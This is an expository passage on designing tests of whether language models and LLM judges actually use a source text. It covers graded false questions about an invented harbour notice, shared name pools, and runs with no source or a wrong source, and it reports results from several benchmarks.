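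Requiring models to name the reason for refusing also makes the scores lower than plain abstention rates. GPT-4o refused all but 4.3% of the single-document questions it should have refused, but chose the right reason for only 54.1%. It also refused more than 60% of the questions it should have answered, which a test without the low level would not have shown.

#### Real names can also be easy

Using real names doesn't by itself make a false question hard. *UAQFact* (Tan, Shao and colleagues, 2025) generated 6,985 unanswerable questions from real names and gave the models no source text. GPT-4 refused 85.7% of them and 22.4% of the answerable ones. One question asked who edited the *Enneads* and also appeared in *The Sixth Sense*. The *Enneads* are ancient philosophical writings and *The Sixth Sense* is a 1999 film, so a model can reject the combination without identifying any editor or actor.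 Another asked which city was twinned with Erfurt from 1957 to 1962. Erfurt's first such partnership began in 1971, so recognizing that this question has no answer requires knowing that date.

Plausibility therefore matters as much as the names, as it did with POPE's absent objects.

### Guessing made-up answers

Questions about invented content can be easy in another way, because models tend to make up similar things. In *Shared Imagination*, Zhou, Xiong and colleagues (2025) had 13 language models write multiple-choice questions about concepts that don't exist, such as which two particles take part in the "Peterson interaction" in physics. Each model also recorded an answer to every question it wrote. All 13 models then answered the questions. Each question had four options, so random guessing would be right 25% of the time.

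When the models answered, they agreed with the recorded answer 54% of the time on average. Zhou and colleagues also had each model write a paragraph about an invented concept and base a question on it. Models chose the recorded answer to these questions 86% of the time without seeing the paragraph. The researchers tried 340 of the questions themselves and chose the recorded answer for about 35% of those written without a paragraph and 55% of those based on one. For most of the models that wrote questions, the recorded answer was the longest option in more than half of the questions based on a paragraph. Choosing the longest option would not be enough to reach 86%, so the models must have used other clues too.

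The paragraphs also made the models more likely to answer. Claude 3 Opus answered 44% of the questions written without a paragraph and 87% of those written from one. The added detail evidently made a non-existent concept look more like an established one.

This supports Glockner and colleagues' suspicion that models did well on NeoQA's questions without the articles because a similar model had written them. Such guessing matters most for the true questions in a test. If a model can guess those and also reject unfamiliar names, it can pass the whole test without reading the source, even if everything in the source is invented. A program that chose the facts at random would prevent this, because no model can predict which of 50 landlords the program has assigned to a lease.

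### A ladder of false questions

An evaluator can find out which shortcut a model uses by writing false questions of increasing difficulty about the same source. Here is a short notice about a harbour:

> The harbour board of Lindmouth will close the north pier on 14 April. Daniel Weiss, the board's engineer, found cracks in six of its supports. Ruth Okafor, who chairs the board, said that ferries would use the south pier during the repairs. Maria Lund, who runs the ferry company, had asked the board to wait until 2 June.

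The last column of the table gives the output of the search program from the start of this section, which here looks for dates as well as names.

| Kind of false question | Example | Correct answer | Search program |
|---|---|---|---|
| invented name | Do the ferries sail to Tavrinholm? | not provided | not provided |
| real but absent name | Do the ferries sail to Rotterdam? | not provided | not provided |
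| absent detail about a present person | Has Daniel Weiss worked for the board for ten years? | not provided | yes |
| swapped roles | Does Maria Lund chair the board? | no | yes |
| altered date | Will the north pier close on 2 June? | no | yes |

The questions about Tavrinholm and Rotterdam differ only in the name. If a model rejects Tavrinholm but accepts Rotterdam, it was probably relying on the unfamiliar name or on the knowledge that Rotterdam is a large port. The correct answer to both is easy to agree on because the notice gives no destinations. If it listed three, the evaluator would have to decide whether the list was complete, as with the French troops.

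Every name in the question about Daniel Weiss's career appears in the notice, so a model has to recognize that the notice mentions him without giving this fact about him. Annotators find it harder to agree on labels for such questions, because people fill gaps with inferences. Most readers would say that Weiss inspected the pier, since he found the cracks, but he could have seen them in a diver's photographs. In *Do Answers to Boolean Questions Need Explanations?*, annotators had two main reasons for rejecting an existing "yes" or "no": the page didn't settle the question, or it was the wrong page, which is much easier to spot. Evaluators can avoid most disputes by asking about details that nothing in the source bears on, such as how long Weiss has had his job.

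When a false question swaps roles, both the person and the role appear in the source, and the model has to check whether they belong together. The answer "no" is correct only if a board has just one chair. "Did Ruth Okafor find the cracks?" is a worse question because Weiss may not have been alone when he found them, so some annotators would choose "no" and others "not provided".

The altered date, 2 June, comes from another part of the notice, so a search for it succeeds. A search for "15 April" would fail, so that date is a weaker choice even though it is closer to the right one. The label is clear because the notice gives one closing date and it isn't 2 June. But a slightly different question, "Will the north pier be closed on 2 June?", can't be answered from the notice, which doesn't give the length of the repairs.

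Some questions that defeat the search program therefore have undisputed labels. Altered dates are usually safer than absent details or swapped roles, but harder questions need more checking than questions about invented names. Rajpurkar and colleagues inspected 100 unanswerable questions from SQuAD 2.0 and found that seven had an answer. A human expert checked 180 questions from each part of RefusalBench and approved 93.1% of those with one document and 88.3% of those with several.

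RefusalBench kept only questions that several language models had all approved. The models often disagreed, and on average they approved 91.0% of their own single-document questions but only 82.1% of one another's. They were worst at writing questions with ambiguity or missing information, although missing-information questions are the ones models handle best when answering. Raha and colleagues also had trouble with "IDK" questions written by models.

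Each false question also needs a true one with similar wording, such as "Does Ruth Okafor chair the board?" If all the questions about Maria Lund were false, her name would be a clue to the answer. The wording should be as similar as possible across kinds of question, because a question that presupposes its content can raise the fabrication rate by itself.

With enough questions of each kind, the pattern of errors can suggest a cause. A model that does well on both kinds of absent name but badly on the other three kinds may be mostly just searching for names. A model that fails only on swapped roles probably finds the right passages but mixes up who did what. A single notice is too short to support these conclusions, so an evaluator would write the same five kinds of question for dozens of sources and report the results for each kind separately.

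### Drawing all names from one pool

Choosing the present and absent names from the same list removes the unfamiliarity clue. If a program shuffles 40 names, puts 20 into the source and keeps the other 20 for false questions, an answerer that judges only by the name will, on average, say "yes" equally often to both groups. Its hit rate then equals its false-alarm rate, so its sensitivity is zero. This holds for any clue in the names, including ones the evaluator hasn't thought of. RIKER's absent landlords come from such a list.

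The names can all be invented, as long as the true questions use them too. A model that says "not provided" to anything unfamiliar will then fail the true questions, which will show up as a low hit rate. If the pool contains only famous names, the model may answer from memory.

The evaluator can't choose the names in an existing news article, but can take the absent names from other articles of the same period on the same subject, where people are likely to be about equally well known. Inventing names that match the real ones is hard. In Brzezinka's Polish data, the number of tokens in an athlete's name alone separated famous names from invented ones with an AUROC of 0.61 or 0.68, depending on how the model splits words. For the follow-up, Brzezinka chose 240 invented names whose lengths matched those of 1,200 real ones, which lowered the AUROC to about 0.5.

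Even with names matched for length, the models' internal activity separated real names from invented ones in all four families. In the Gemma-4 and Qwen3 models, the signal hardly varied between famous and obscure real names, so it may have reflected something about the invented names other than their rarity. A random draw from one pool removes the need to identify that difference.

A common pool doesn't stop the search program, which would still find that a reserved name is missing from the source, even if the name is familiar. To defeat the program, some false questions have to use names that the source contains, as the last three kinds on the ladder do.

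### Keeping some easy questions

Easy false questions are still useful as a check of minimum competence. Their labels are nearly certain, so a wrong answer is unlikely to be due to an error in the answer key. If a judge accepts an easy false question, such as one about ferries to Tavrinholm, there is little point in analysing how it handles harder ones with swapped roles. The evaluator should first check whether the prompt contained the source, whether the instructions allowed "not provided", and whether the program read the answers correctly.

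A question that a short program can answer may still be hard for a language model, especially when the source is long. A word search could answer RIKER's questions about people absent from the source, yet many models often made up answers to its false questions. Dropping such questions because they are too easy in principle would have hidden a serious failure.

Easy false questions need a separate score, because a combined score depends on what share of the questions are easy. Suppose a model gets 98% of the easy false questions right and 40% of the hard ones. With equal numbers of each, it scores 69%. If four in five are easy, it scores 86%, though its accuracy on each kind is unchanged. About 30 easy questions are enough for a basic check, since a model that gets all of them right probably has an error rate below 10% on questions of that kind. Remaining effort is better spent on writing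 and checking the harder ones.

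## Removing or swapping the source

A hard false question rules out some shortcuts, but a correct answer doesn't prove that the model read the source. Suppose the notice about the pier lists Ruth Okafor as chair of the harbour board, and a model answers "no" when asked whether Maria Lund is the chair. The model may have read the notice, or it may have answered "no" because it tends to do so or because it assumes that few people chair a harbour board. In either of the last two cases, it would give the same answer without the notice.

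An evaluator can ask the same questions with the source, without it, and with a wrong source, which is another text of the same kind and length that doesn't contain the answers.

### The gain from the source

The gain from the source is the difference between two accuracies, both scored against the original answer key:

$$\text{gain} = \text{accuracy with the source} - \text{accuracy without it}$$

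The calculation should leave out questions whose correct answer is "not provided". A careful model gives that answer both when the text lacks the information and when there is no text, so its gain from having the text is zero on these questions, however well it reads.

The table uses made-up figures for a test with equal numbers of "yes" and "no" answers. The model may also reply "not provided", which scores zero here.

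| What the model does | True source | No source | Wrong source | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| reads, and abstains if the text lacks the answer | 95% | 0% | 0% | 95 points |
| reads, and guesses if the text lacks the answer | 95% | 50% | 50% | 45 points |
| knows most answers, but follows any text it gets | 95% | 90% | 0% | 5 points |
| knows most answers, and ignores the text | 90% | 90% | 90% | 0 points |
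| always says "yes" | 50% | 50% | 50% | 0 points |

A large gain shows that the model uses the source, but its size also depends on how the model behaves without one. The first two models read the source equally well, yet one gains about twice as much as the other.

A small gain in score from adding the source is harder to interpret. Two of the models already answer most of the questions correctly without it, so it can hardly raise their scores. Swapping in the wrong source shows which of the two relies on the text, because only that model stops giving the answers it gave without a source.

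Using recent news as the source makes it harder for models to answer from memory, but doesn't prevent it. *OKBench* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2025) used GPT-4.1 to write 2,350 multiple-choice questions from a day's news in March 2025. Guessing would get 25% right. Without the articles, the smallest models in three families got 27% to 31% right, and the largest got 54% to 57%. Li and colleagues explain that some questions concerned ongoing stories, such as an election that had been in the news for months. Others didn't require the news, such as one asking when the boxer George Foreman was born.

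With the right article, most models above about 4 billion parameters scored 90% to 95%, while the smallest scored 55% to 60%. The smallest models gained roughly 30 points and the largest roughly 40. These gains look similar, although the small models were limited by trouble reading and the large ones by having less room to improve.

Evaluators can also use the no-source run to discard questions. In *RECON* (2026), a test of memory in AI agents, three models first tried all 1,604 questions without the case files. The researchers dropped the 190 questions (11.8%) that more than one model answered correctly. As the paper points out, a low no-source score for those three models on the remaining questions is partly a result of this selection, so it isn't an independent baseline.

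When the source material is invented or altered, models can score close to zero without it. *Agentic Context Learning with Self-Discovered Specification* (2026) reports that GPT-5.1, without the accompanying text, solved under 1% of the tasks in CL-Bench, a benchmark built largely from such material. Almost all of a model's score on those tasks must therefore come from the text.

### A judge with no source, a wrong one and the right one

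Nitish Kumar, Prateik Pothuneedi and Greg Bandak tried all three conditions on a language-model judge in *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot*, published in October 2026. They used RAGTruth, a collection of answers that AI assistants wrote from retrieved passages, with errors marked by human annotators. In one answer, the assistant wrote that the passages weren't enough to determine the cost of adding a second floor to a house, although one passage gave a price range per square foot. The judge found nothing wrong in three attempts when given only the answer, but caught the error when also given the passages.

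The comparison covered 250 answers containing a total of 384 marked errors, plus 50 error-free answers. Gemini 2.5 Flash judged each answer three times, and the researchers pooled all the problems it flagged, which partly explains the high counts. The wrong source was the material for another item, matched for task and length.

| Source given to the judge | Share of marked errors found | False accusations per error-free answer |
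|---|---|---|
| none | 0.607 | 12.4 |
| another item's | 0.761 | 20.9 |
| the true one | 0.923 | 7.5 |

The figure of 12.4 comes from a larger run with 100 error-free answers, so the comparison isn't exact.

Looking only at the errors found would suggest that irrelevant passages help a judge. This rise surprised the researchers, who had predicted that the share of errors found would stay within three points of the no-source result. They wrote down each of their 83 predictions before the runs it covered, and 32 of the 81 they tested met their preset thresholds. They kept the list in a private repository, so outsiders can't check when they wrote it.

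The rise is misleading because the judge simply complained more, and some of the extra complaints happened to land on real errors. A rough calculation shows how far luck could go. Without a source, the judge missed 39.3% of the errors. Suppose that every complaint has the same chance of hitting a given error, and that the number of complaints grows by 69%, as it did on the error-free answers. The share missed should then fall to

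$$0.393^{1.69} \approx 0.21$$

so the judge would find about 79% of the errors by complaining more, without any better judgment. It actually found 76%. Luck can't explain the result with the true source, where the judge found 92% of the errors while making fewer false accusations.

Another checker in the same study is an even clearer example. It used a small model to test whether one sentence follows from another. Without a source, it called every claim unsupported and therefore found every marked error.

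The share of errors the judge found also depends on how the researchers matched complaints to errors. A small language model decided whether each complaint pointed at a marked error, and no person checked its decisions. By this method, on a larger sample of 400 answers, the judge found 65% of the errors without the source and 91% with it. A stricter method, which looked for overlapping quotations, gave 95% without the source and 92% with it. The false accusations are stronger evidence, since any complaint about an error-free answer is false.

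In another collection, FRANK, the articles helped only by reducing false accusations. Without them, the judge flagged 93% of the faulty sentences in news summaries, but also 80% of the correct ones. With them, it flagged only 31% of the correct sentences and a slightly smaller share of the faulty ones. An evaluator who counted only the errors found would have concluded that the articles made the judge worse.

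Balanced accuracy, which counts both kinds of mistake, is therefore a better measure of how much a judge gains from the source. On 1,100 claims with human labels, three judges scored between 0.565 and 0.587 without the source and between 0.775 and 0.795 with it. The most expensive judge cost 10 to 17 times as much as the cheapest but was hardly better. On summaries of long documents, the source raised balanced accuracy only from 0.689 to 0.700, which suggests that the judge made little use of it.

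A correct text can still be the wrong source for a judge to check against. When the judge got a human-written reference summary instead of the article, its balanced accuracy on FRANK was 0.552, no better than the 0.565 it scored without either text. Adding the summary to the article lowered the score from 0.769 to 0.618. The researchers think the judge treated anything missing from the summary as an error. A reference answer did help on questions with only one correct answer.

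False accusations do more damage when another model acts on them. In a test of following instructions, two models revised their responses after reading complaints from a judge that had seen neither the instructions nor any other source. The share of requirements they met fell from 84% to 70%. When the models were told to revise but given no complaints, the share rose to 87%.

### No text and the wrong text are different baselines

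*The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* also covers models that answer questions themselves. Two models answered 500 questions with different background material:

| Material | Llama 3.1 8B | Claude Haiku 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| none | 32% | 45% |
| another question's | 20% | 20% |
| a plausible false answer | 36% | 33% |
| half of the right material | 78% | 81% |
| all of it | 93% | 95% |

With the right material, Llama scored 61 points higher than it did with no material, and Haiku scored 50 points higher. Their gains over their scores with the wrong material were 73 and 74 points. Haiku's smaller gain over its score with no material reflects its prior knowledge rather than worse use of the material.

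Removing the source can also make a model abstain, and substituting a wrong one can make it abstain more often. Wen, Howe and Wang (2024), in *Characterizing LLM Abstention Behavior in Science QA with Context Perturbations*, removed or replaced the texts for questions from four datasets. On answerable questions from SQuAD 2.0, GPT-3.5 abstained 4% of the time with the right paragraph, 41% with none and 99% with a random one.

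A low score without the source text does not show that a model is unable to guess the answers. The model may abstain because it notices that the text is missing, yet fill gaps from memory when it has a text. An evaluator who wants to know how many answers a model could guess should therefore forbid abstention in one no-source run, since a run that allows it measures what the model does when it has nothing to read.

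Removing or swapping the text also biased answers to yes/no questions. On the biomedical questions of BioASQ, GPT-4o was right 98% of the time with the correct text. Without a text, it was right 49% of the time and abstained on 46% of the questions. With a random text, it never abstained, and its accuracy fell to 34%. Wen and colleagues found that random texts pushed models toward "no". Without a text, GPT-3.5 leaned toward "yes" in the errors they examined, and kept answering "yes" when they replaced a key word with its opposite. A gain calculated from either the no-text or the random-text baseline would therefore partly measure response bias.

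The prompt contributed to this. It told models to answer yes/no questions with only "yes" or "no", although it also allowed "unanswerable". When the researchers removed the instruction to answer only "yes" or "no", two models that had almost never abstained on these questions abstained much more often.

A more careful method removes only the evidence and leaves the rest of the text in place, so models can't tell from a missing text that the question is unanswerable. *FaithEval* (Ming, Purushwalkam and colleagues, 2025) did this for about 2,400 questions. One was whether more people in Dallas carpooled or used public transport in 2009. The altered text gave figures only for 2015, so the correct reply was "unknown". Phi-3-medium, a small model from Microsoft, got 75.8% of the questions right with the original texts and 7.4% with the altered ones. Across all 18 models, accuracy fell by 13.6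 to 68.4 percentage points.

### Texts that contradict what the model knows

Removing the evidence from a text shows what a model does when the text has no answer. If the text instead gives a different answer from the one the model learned in training, a single reply can show which one the model used.

FaithEval includes about 1,000 school science questions paired with false texts. One is about why a tree branch floats, and its text presents wood as magnetic. GPT-4o answered 96.3% of the questions correctly without a text. With the false texts, it gave the answer that the text supported only 47.5% of the time, compared with 95% for people on a sample. The correct answer changed between the two tests, so the difference between GPT-4o's scores doesn't measure how much the source helped or hurt.

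A model can score low on texts that contradict facts it has learned even if it can read them. Basmov, Goldberg and Tsarfaty (2024), in *LLMs' Reading Comprehension Is Affected by Parametric Knowledge*, started from 50 simple facts that ChatGPT had learned, such as that Mary Wollstonecraft fought for women's rights. They changed the cause to immigrants' rights, or replaced Wollstonecraft with an invented people, the Zogloxians. GPT-3.5 scored below 70 out of 100 on the contradictory sentences but nearly perfectly on those with invented names. It could understand the sentences, so the conflict with learned facts must have caused the errors.

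Llama 2 and Mixtral followed the plain contradictory sentences. When Basmov and colleagues made the sentences hypothetical, so that something only "could have been" the case, these models often answered from memory when they should have abstained, which a test with only plain statements would not have shown.

#### How the text is altered

Studies of conflicts between a text and a model's trained answer have produced very different results. In a 2021 study, models kept their trained answer about 47% of the time, while in another they followed the text about 96% of the time. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (Jeripity Venkata, 2026) attributes the gap to how the researchers altered the texts. The first study replaced a name but left the rest of the passage pointing to the original person, while the second used fluent passages written around the new answer. Evaluators should therefore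 rewrite everything in a passage that depends on the altered fact.

Newer models mostly follow a text that contradicts the facts. Jeripity Venkata gave five models a false sentence about each of 450 facts, such as who directed a film. Claude Sonnet 4.6 followed it 99.1% of the time and GPT-5.5 98.4%. When these two models gave their own answer before seeing the false sentence, the rates fell to 85.1% and 84.0%. The models followed the false sentence less often when the fact concerned something well known.

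#### What the prompt asks for

When Jeripity Venkata told the five models to use their own knowledge, they followed the false sentence only 6% to 71% of the time. How often a model follows a text therefore depends on the prompt as well as the model.

Lai and Huang (2026) found in *FutureBench* that telling a model to be careful can make it follow false texts more often. They gave models news questions with a true, a false or an uninformative passage. One prompt told the models to use both the passage and their own knowledge and, if the two conflicted, to give the answer they believed. Another told them to check whether the passage was sufficient and trustworthy, then answer from it or abstain. On questions about events before its training data ended, o4-mini adopted the false answer 34% of the time with the first prompt and 87% with the second.

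The second prompt also lowered GPT-5.1's accuracy on true passages, from 92.3% to 62.5%, almost entirely because the model abstained more. A model can't verify a passage just by rereading it, because a false story can be coherent.

Lai and Huang count it as an error when a model adopts a false answer from the text, while Ming and colleagues count it as correct. Both choices make sense, since the first study is about resisting misinformation and the second is about sticking to a document. However, the same model could do well on one test and badly on the other.

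There is a similar disagreement about how a model should respond when the text is irrelevant. Shaier, Hunter and von der Wense (2024), in *Desiderata for the Context Use of Question Answering Systems*, argue that an ideal model follows a relevant text even when it contradicts the model's training, but ignores an irrelevant text and still answers if it knows the answer. In a test of whether a model keeps to its source, the right reply to an irrelevant text is "not provided". The evaluator has to state in the prompt which response is wanted, and use the same wording in every run that includes a text.

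### What the extra runs cost

Repeating a test once without the source and once with a wrong source requires no new questions or labels, so the main expense is computing time. Jeripity Venkata paid about $95 for 8,970 short requests, or roughly one cent each. At that rate, both extra runs of a 300-question test would cost about $6.

Long documents make the wrong-source run more expensive. If each of 300 questions comes with a 128,000-token document, the run uses about 38 million input tokens. At the list prices in the judge study, that costs about $12 with Gemini 2.5 Flash and $190 with Claude Opus 4.8. The no-source run stays cheap because it leaves out the document.

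Testing a sample of the questions is often enough. If a model gets 95% of 50 questions right with the source and 35% without it, the margin of error on the 60-point gain is about 15 points. Altered texts take more of people's time, because someone has to check that the changes removed or replaced only the answer.

### What each control misses

The program that searches the source for names passes the source-removal test. It answers "yes" to every true question when given the harbour notice, and "not provided" when given no notice or a different one. Its gain on true questions is 100 points, the same as a perfect reader's. But a false question with swapped roles reveals that it only matches names, because it also answers "yes" when asked whether Maria Lund chairs the board.

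Removing the source also does not show whether a model will accept a false detail when it has the text. A judge may do much better with the source than without it and still accept a wrong date.

Removing the source exposes correct answers that came from memory, plausibility or a fixed habit, and the evaluator doesn't have to know which. If a model rejects most of the near-misses without the notice, rejecting them with the notice is weak evidence that it read the notice. False questions alone can't reveal this, because the model answers them correctly.

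When the right answer to a question is "not provided", removing the source doesn't change it, so the evaluator can add the missing fact instead. If the notice now says that the ferries sail to Rotterdam, the right answer to "Do the ferries sail to Rotterdam?" becomes "yes". A model that still replies "not provided" wasn't basing that answer on the notice.

Swapping two names in the source combines both controls. If Ruth Okafor and Maria Lund trade places in the notice, the question "Does Maria Lund chair the board?" changes from false to true while its wording stays the same. A model that reads the notice changes its answer from "no" to "yes". A model that leans toward "no" answers "no" both times, and the search program answers "yes" both times. Both people are invented, so the model can't have learned the answer in training.
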